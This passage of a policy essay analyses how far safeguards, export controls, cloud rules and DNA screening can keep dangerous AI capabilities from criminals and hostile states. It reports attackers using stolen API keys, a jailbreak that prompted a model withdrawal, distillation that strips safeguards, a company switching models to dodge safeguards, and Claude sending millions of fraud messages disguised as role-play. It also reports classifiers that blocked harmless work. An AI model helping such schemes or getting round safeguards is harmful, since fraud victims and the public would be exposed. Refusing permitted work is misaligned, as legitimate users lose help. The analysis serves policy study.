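- A hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model.
- Members of an extortion gang stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

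A know-your-customer check doesn't catch a stolen API key, because the key's owner is a genuine customer. Developers could do more against such theft by making keys expire, capping each key's use, and alerting the owner when that use suddenly changes. Resold access is somewhat unreliable, though. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their passwords.

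A ban by one developer also leaves other developers' models available. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Some misuse can also be recognised only by looking across many conversations and accounts. In the dating-app fraud, Claude played thousands of invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but the operator's instructions read like ordinary role-play.

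The barriers have held better around models that few people can reach. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every route failed. Developers can guard access much more easily for a few known organisations than for millions of strangers.

### Protecting the weights

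Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without refusals, monitoring or the risk of a ban. The EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues find that malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act itself, whereas the voluntary code of practice requires extensive measures against both misuse and intrusion. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

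A developer can limit which employees can copy the weights and how fast data can leave the systems that store them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. If those systems could send out no more than a gigabyte an hour, copying the model would take about six weeks, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. Without such a limit, the model's size would do little to prevent theft. The extortion gang in Anthropic's report took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider.

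The most likely thief of a frontier model is a state, which would probably keep the model to itself. The theft would then immediately give the capability to one hostile government, but not to every criminal. Rules on AI development stop a hostile state from stealing a model by binding the honest developer that built it, so they work in this case even if, as Koonin objects, they bind only honest developers.

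### What an open release gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls. It can't see who is using the model, ban anyone, fix newly discovered weaknesses in copies that people already have, or take the model back. People can remove the safeguards deliberately, and Williams and colleagues add that modifications can also weaken safety features by accident and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. Requiring that developer to prevent misuse therefore does much less to prevent it after the release than before.

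Taking down the official copy achieves little. ARTEX, for example, spread after it was removed from GitHub. Developers can keep a given capability from outlaws only until the first open-weight model has it.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually estimate the lag by measuring how long ago the best closed model reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, estimates the lag of individual open models by comparing their scores with earlier frontier scores.

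Others have looked specifically at hacking skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *How far behind are open models* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

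| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
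| *How far behind are open models* | 17 tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that open models are further behind than most of these figures imply. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. The lag also grows until a strong open model comes out, then suddenly shrinks. For hacking, six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate, but it could easily be off by a few months either way.

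Copying from closed models may be one reason the lag isn't longer. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba later collected more than 151 million in under three months, according to Anthropic's September report. A model trained on these exchanges doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards.

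One of these cases suggests that safeguards against misuse can also slow down copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the open model with the best hacking skills in Barry's comparison, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. If only one company is careful, copiers will go to the others, which is a good argument for a law that covers them all. However, Anthropic has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying, and nobody knows how long the lag would be without copying.

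### What the lag buys

Suppose a dangerous capability appears in closed models first and in open models *L* months later. If the closed models' developers have no safeguards, outlaws can rent the capability on the first day. If a rule makes the developers keep outlaws out, the outlaws have to wait for the open models, so the rule delays them by *L* months.

This is the most it can buy. Outlaws might find a lasting jailbreak, a steady supply of stolen keys or a leaked copy of the weights before then. If they do so after *k* months, the time bought is

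min(*L*, *k*)

If the lag is six months and safeguards fail after two, the rule delays outlaws by two months. Making the safeguards last two years would extend the delay only to six months. Stricter duties on closed developers cannot extend the delay beyond the lag unless they also lengthen the lag, for example by preventing distillation.

With several closed developers, *k* depends on the one with the weakest safeguards. The rule deserves credit only for precautions that companies would not have taken anyway, and Anthropic divided its model into Fable and Mythos though no law required it. A legal minimum would probably do most of its good at the least careful of the leading companies.

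The UK AI Security Institute's tests show how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking. The institute builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both of these OpenAI models broke into a hardened network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

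The December test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. But each attempt cost $168, so once outlaws can run an equivalent model themselves, the cost will not keep them from this capability for long.

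| Capability in the institute's tests | Shown in closed models | In open models if the lag is 4 months | If it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a small, weakly defended network | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Breaking into a hardened company network | December 2026 | April 2027 | July 2027 |

These dates are rough forecasts. The lag is estimated mostly from other kinds of tests and may differ for attacks on whole networks. GPT-6 Astra came out some time before the institute published its result, so the second row may be a little late.

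If the forecasts are about right, the barriers will keep each new hacking skill from outlaws for roughly half a year. Outlaws will stay that far behind the frontier for as long as the barriers and the lag last. This delay has very little value unless defenders are using the better models.

### Restricting dangerous releases

Some people want the law to stop developers from releasing the weights of any model above a certain level of danger. The best argument for this is that a developer who holds back a model can still release it if tests later show it is safe, but can't undo a release if tests show it is dangerous. This argument is strongest for engineered pathogens, where a single outlaw could cause a catastrophe.

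A national ban on releasing open models can keep a dangerous capability from outlaws only until an open model from another country reaches the same danger level. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, the American model Amazon Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had banned Ergo's release, an outlaw could have downloaded the more capable Kimi instead, so the ban would have caused no delay. It would have caused some delay if the American model had been the first to cross the danger level, and a much longer one if China had adopted the same restriction.

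The first open model with a dangerous capability causes most of the harm. A sensible rule would therefore focus on that first release and lapse once similar models were freely available, because after that it would restrict honest developers without keeping the capability from outlaws.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has a broader objection to long-term restrictions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing model weights and requiring safeguards. She points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

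Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first the authorities could watch a few enrichment plants. In the end they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on a fixed AI capability would similarly become more invasive and less effective every year. Her objection doesn't apply to rules that follow the frontier, since the most advanced models still need enormous resources. It also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, where she is less confident that society could adapt.

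### The case for open weights

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argues that open models give people tools they could not have rented from a large company. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

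Most of this would continue under a narrow restriction. A model small enough to run on a phone and examine cassava leaves will not cross a danger level for hacking or biological weapons. The restriction would have more effect on companies that want to compete at the frontier by giving their weights away, and on researchers who need the strongest models' weights to study how they work. Security teams may also prefer a model they can run on their own machines, especially if a company or a government could switch off the alternative.

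Either side can cite the short lag. People who favour open release can say that a ban would delay outlaws by only a few months, and their opponents can reply that waiting a few months is a small sacrifice for honest users. The reply is fair if the wait is short and has a fixed end. But a company whose strategy is to release the best open model may lose its market to a foreign competitor during those months. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

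### Using the time to prepare

Toner instead proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what outlaws will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, she suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into common defensive software and planning for recovery after large attacks. For biology, she suggests checks on who can buy key materials, better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and work on vaccines that protect against many pathogens. She says experts in those fields would draw up better lists.

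Defenders can start preparing before a capability exists if somebody predicts it. With *F* months of warning before it first appears, and another *L* months before outlaws get it, defenders have *F* + *L* months to prepare. If they need *D* months, they will be exposed for *D* − *F* − *L* months, or not at all if this is negative. The preparation times below are invented.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag | With a 7-month lag and 6 months' warning |
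|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing an urgent software repair | 1 month | None | None | None |
| Replacing a hospital's outdated systems | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | None |
| Developing and stockpiling a new vaccine | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months | 23 months |

The lag before outlaws obtain a dangerous capability helps most with defences of middling difficulty. Organisations can install a fix in time even if the lag is short, while the lag alone won't be long enough to develop a new vaccine. A few more months, or a decent forecast, could give a hospital enough time to protect itself. The tests that regulators ask frontier developers to run are therefore more useful if defenders get the results while they can still act on them.

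Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". The institute's results are uncomfortably close to that case. Models went from beating a weak network to beating a hardened one in about eight months, less time than many hospitals would need to replace their computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), trust containment even less. They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. A fraudulent email may look like an ordinary business message, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email system. They also warn that efforts to keep AI in a few hands concentrate power and make society more fragile.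 The dating-app fraud supports their point about context, since Claude's messages looked like role-play.

This kind of resilience is useful whether the lag is three months or ten, and it also protects people when a safeguard fails or a state steals the weights. But it takes time to build, and barriers around closed models provide some of that time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue more moderately that society should adapt as well as restrict capabilities. They expect restrictions to become less feasible as developers multiply, and note that these also block good uses.

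The disagreement may be narrower than it sounds. When Toner presses people who advocate nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own view. The two sides still disagree about how much freedom and money society should give up for each extra month.

Delaying the spread of most hacking capabilities helps only if defenders use the time, but delaying the spread of the ability to engineer pathogens reduces risk even if they don't. Suppose that the spread of this ability raises the chance of a man-made epidemic by one percentage point a year. A six-month delay then avoids about half a percentage point of risk. That could justify a much stricter rule for biology than for hacking.

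### When the rules keep defenders out

A restriction can waste the lag before outlaws catch up if it also stops defenders from using the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group, about 150 organisations according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company took less than three months to go from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. That version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. On the same day, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for what its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers".

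Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. Poireault reports that the reason was a jailbreak. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks the jailbreak. An October 2026 article in Lawfare describes the arrangement that grew out of such interventions as a de facto licensing system, even though the June executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing.

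The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a tenth of the six- or seven-month lead. It may have been worthwhile for Fable, which anyone could use and which returned with a better safeguard. It is harder to justify for Mythos, because its users were defenders whom Anthropic had selected with the government, and they were already allowed to do much of what a jailbreak would have unlocked. A rule that let the authorities suspend public access without cutting off vetted users would have avoided most of the loss.

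Ordinary safeguards routinely block honest users. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers cautious at launch, and said they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early tests in November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks were stopping harmless work, and a law that fixed the classifiers' settings in June would have preserved those mistakes.

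Access for defenders has also widened. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in the company's security product. It also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in Firefox. If Mozilla repairs a flaw before open models can find it, outlaws cannot use it against people who install the update.

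But each new organisation with access could leak a key. If each has a one in 10,000 chance per month of losing a key to criminals, the chance of at least one leak in six months is about 9% with 150 organisations and about 59% with 1,500. Wider access may still be worthwhile, because a developer can cancel a stolen key as soon as it notices the theft, whereas a flaw that no defender had the tools to find stays open until somebody else finds it.

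## Can controls on chips, cloud computing and DNA synthesis hold against evaders?

An outlaw can download an open-weight model, but the chips to train a new one and the DNA to build a virus have to be manufactured and delivered, and authorities can usually find the suppliers. As with banks and phone carriers, controls on suppliers work best when the suppliers are few and slow to replace, misuse is visible, and a supplier has more to lose than to gain by ignoring it.

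### The chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and has changed them several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models.

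| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on more kinds of chip |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules; lifted in July |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for chips up to Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and limits on renting chips to Chinese companies |

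Chip export controls depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

The suppliers of these chips are few and hard to replace. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. China's best alternative is Huawei. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. That gives Huawei roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total output of computing power. The chip controls are weak on the other two conditions, visibility and incentives.

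### How many chips got through

Smugglers typically have a company outside China buy the chips, then send them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to lawful buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The two methods should agree because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user. Their ranges overlap heavily.

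Two earlier estimates come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) and the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

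Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's first approach also depends on a guess that about 25% of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI based that guess partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Customs data contain many innocent errors, but a gap of $3.2 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the other estimates. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a later, higher figure from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which claims that restricted Nvidia chips using more than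 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That would be around a million H100s, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of suspected chip diversions. Large cases may be easier to find, but if the list is at all representative, closing a few smuggling channels would matter far more than catching students with a small number of chips in their luggage.

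### Sellers who don't look closely

In the largest prosecution so far, the Justice Department charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025. Most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list have not yet been proved in court.

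Smuggling pays well enough to survive a lot of seizures. If chips sell in China for 1 + *m* times what they cost, and the authorities seize a share *i* of shipments, smuggling makes money as long as

*i* < *m* / (1 + *m*)

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Leaving aside smugglers' other costs, the authorities would therefore have to seize between a third and a half of all smuggled shipments before smugglers lost money. The 25% in Epoch AI's guess is below that range, and it refers to detection, which often comes after the chips have gone.

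The threat of prison makes evading chip export controls less attractive to people who work at American companies, but not to dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to find the violators, is also small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calls it under-resourced and reports that its enforcement budget has fallen in real terms even though it has more to enforce.

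Nvidia's certification of Megaspeed shows how a gatekeeper can miss warning signs. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened its controls. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips with the help of outside financing and a commitment from Alibaba.

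Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 or so went to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. McGuire notes that companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

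Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he admitted smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire describes Huang's answers as evasive. Huang also said he could not be held accountable for the companies his customers sold to.

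That last answer describes the incentive problem fairly well. A seller that asks few questions keeps the sale and can later say it didn't know. American export law treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove the ignorance was deliberate. Phone carriers behaved much like these sellers when they accepted a customer's word about its numbers.

Nvidia has more to lose than a small phone carrier, and it has started to act more like Visa by appointing a chief compliance officer and developing software to help detect smuggled chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a report that Nvidia has also told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The test is crude because a company could pass it and still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers, but it is easier to check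 than a promise.

### Limiting China's total

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from buying hundreds of thousands of banned chips, but they appear to have worked much better at limiting China's total computing power.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out how many Huawei chips that would support. They arrived at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A site of this size is visible from space, although Koonin argued that AI development offers inspectors nothing like an enrichment plant. The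 photographs can't show who uses the chips or for what.

China's whole stock of chips is a fairer measure than the Horinger figure, which reflects Huawei's position more than China's. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would fill eight Horingers. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up a third of China's stock and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025. On those estimates, smuggling increased China's stock by half, but China still had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power. Without the smuggled chips, it would have had about 6%. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

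The exact effect of the controls is unknown because nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them. But Chinese companies paid smugglers well over the normal price, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get enough chips legally.

Despite a shortage of chips, Chinese models lag less than Chinese chips do. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier by months, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. Copying from American models and renting chips abroad probably explain part of the difference. The shortage may do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run at once and how many copies of a finished model they can put to work. The number of copies is important to a government that wants thousands of AI agents looking for flaws in foreign networks.

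Washington could also undo the limit itself by allowing more legal sales. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow legal sales of up to a million chips to China. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so sales on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for two years of smuggling. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

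Supporters of these sales argue that a ban pushes China to develop its own chips, which is a version of the perversity thesis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that allowing sales doesn't appear to have changed China's drive to replace American technology. If China will build its own industry either way, selling it chips in the meantime mainly increases its supply.

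The limit should last several more years. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, because it can't buy the machines that print the densest chips and China is unlikely to produce its own before then. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-speed memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

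Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. A smuggler can hide a server in an ordinary shipment, but the most advanced chipmaking machines are enormous, need constant maintenance and come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 Congress will pass the MATCH Act, which would extend the ban to the best ASML machines China can still buy.

### Renting instead of buying

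Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could usually rent them in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet. This was generally legal, and the Institute for Security and Technology called it the "path of least resistance" for companies that wanted to avoid the export controls. These companies switched to a lawful alternative, as telemarketers did when they called unlisted households instead.

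In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting requirement was based. ChinaTalk argues that without a similar scheme the government can't enforce its existing policies or find out how companies evade them.

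The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is narrower, because it depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

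BIS issued the rule in interim final form, so it is already binding but may change after public comments close on 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The firm also notes that the same document removed an export classification for AI model weights, which was left over from a Biden-era framework that the administration had declined to enforce.

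Cloud companies seem to be taking the rule seriously. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Compliant companies would be expected to do this, but the figure also shows how much they have to gain by not asking who owns a customer. Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper, so it would have passed a customer check that looked only at the address on the contract.

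### Large training runs and small users

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

A company training a frontier model can't easily stay below this threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 760 H100s about ten years at 40% of their theoretical speed. Renting from several linked data centres wouldn't help, because the threshold treats linked data centres as one. Renting from unconnected companies would be slow, since the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. The company would also need thousands of chips for weeks or months, and few data centre operators could supply that many without noticing.

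Someone who only wants to use a downloaded model needs very little computing power. A model with a trillion parameters just fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s, if each parameter takes one byte. That server provides about 1% of the threshold. A criminal who rents it looks to the cloud company like any of the businesses, universities and hobbyists renting the same machine. Smaller models run on a home computer, with no cloud company to check the user.

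Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would bring in a vast number of ordinary customers and very few criminals. It would also miss criminals from most of the world, because the rule covers only companies based in the listed countries. Cloud checks can therefore delay a hostile developer trying to build a dangerous model, but they can't stop people from downloading one that has already been published.

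### How DNA companies screen orders

AI models can give people knowledge that once took years to learn, but someone who wanted to build a virus would still need physical materials. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it, and most orders are for harmless research. Koonin, who opposes most controls on AI capabilities, supports screening DNA orders.

A DNA provider that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist asks the customer what the DNA is for. The provider also checks customers' identities and whether they have a plausible reason for ordering. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to do this, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

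DNA synthesis providers have better incentives to block dangerous customers than chip sellers do. Dangerous orders bring in negligible income, and one scandal could ruin the company. But screening takes staff and delays deliveries, so a provider that skips it can charge a little less. A legal screening requirement would remove that advantage, which helps explain why the industry itself supports one, as Hopkins (2026) observes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

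In most countries, providers can still legally sell DNA without screening. Hopkins describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

The U.S. policy on DNA screening covers only science that the federal government funds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the system as workable. Only Congress can extend it to other buyers, and the Initiative says the text of a law to do so already exists.

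Requiring federal research grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders can also obstruct terrorists, even though they are unlikely to have such grants. A provider has to screen or lose the grantees' business, and it may find it simpler to check every order than to keep two systems. Hopkins makes a similar point about foreign providers, which may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. These rules only influence providers that want the business of compliant buyers.

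### Providers that don't screen

If providers with 80% of the DNA synthesis market screen their orders, a bad actor can still order from the other 20%. One successful order might be enough, so high coverage is less reassuring for DNA than for spam or sales calls.

How much the remaining providers matter depends on what the outlaw knows. Suppose that a share *s* of providers screen perfectly and a buyer tries them at random. On average, the number of refusals before the first success is

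*s* / (1 − *s*)

A buyer who tries DNA synthesis providers at random will be refused an average of 4 times before finding one that doesn't screen if 80% of providers screen, 19 times if 95% do and 99 times if 99% do. If providers report suspicious orders to the police, the police will probably visit someone who has been refused 19 times. But a buyer who already knows which provider doesn't screen won't be refused at all. Wider screening is therefore much better at stopping buyers who lack this knowledge, and it does little to stop the others until almost every provider screens.

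Providers that do screen also make mistakes. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them filled the order. The result shows that a promise to screen is poor evidence of how well a provider does it. Because the researchers set out to defeat the checks, it doesn't show that screening fails 95% of the time against a careless buyer. A law could require regular tests like this, with the details going only to the provider and the regulator. Hopkins recommends more independent screening companies, along with the technical benchmarks that the US standards agency is developing.

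Benchtop synthesisers will make screening harder because they let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, so no provider sees the order. The obvious place for a check is the sale of the machine, because there are few manufacturers and they know their customers. Manufacturers can also build screening into the machine so that it won't make dangerous sequences. But a manufacturer may lose track of a machine when its owner sells it, and a machine sold without built-in screening may stay in use for years. Existing machines are still limited in what they can make, which gives lawmakers a chance to set standards before better ones are widely used.

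DNA synthesis screening is meant to be one of several defences. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers screening and safeguards for AI models in a chapter on prevention, and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers and responding.

### Amateurs, criminals and states

Those who might evade these controls differ in money, skill and patience. Amateurs work alone or with a few friends and depend on what they can download or order. Organised criminals can pay for front companies and stolen accounts, but they want a profit. A state can spend billions, wait for years and protect its agents from arrest.

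| Control | Amateurs | Organised criminals | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Almost no effect, as they need few chips | Almost no effect on their own use; some make money from smuggling | Limit China's total computing power until about 2030, unless Washington allows large sales |
| Cloud customer checks | No effect on small-scale use | Little effect, as they seldom train large models | Hinder large rentals abroad from early 2027, for as long as regulators can see through front companies |
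| DNA screening | Stops many of them, until unscreened providers or machines are easy to find | Delays those who want DNA, perhaps by months | Little effect, as they can make their own |

The durations for criminals and amateurs are judgements, because nobody has measured them. The entry for states under chip exports is better supported, but it concerns China. A poorer state with no chip industry would find the controls harder to overcome, although it could still download a Chinese model.

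Chip and cloud controls mainly constrain states, which Koonin considers beyond the reach of regulation. They can work without a hostile government's consent because they bind companies in California, Taiwan and Singapore. They limit how much advanced AI that government can run but don't keep it from having any, and a state with a few thousand good chips can still do serious damage.

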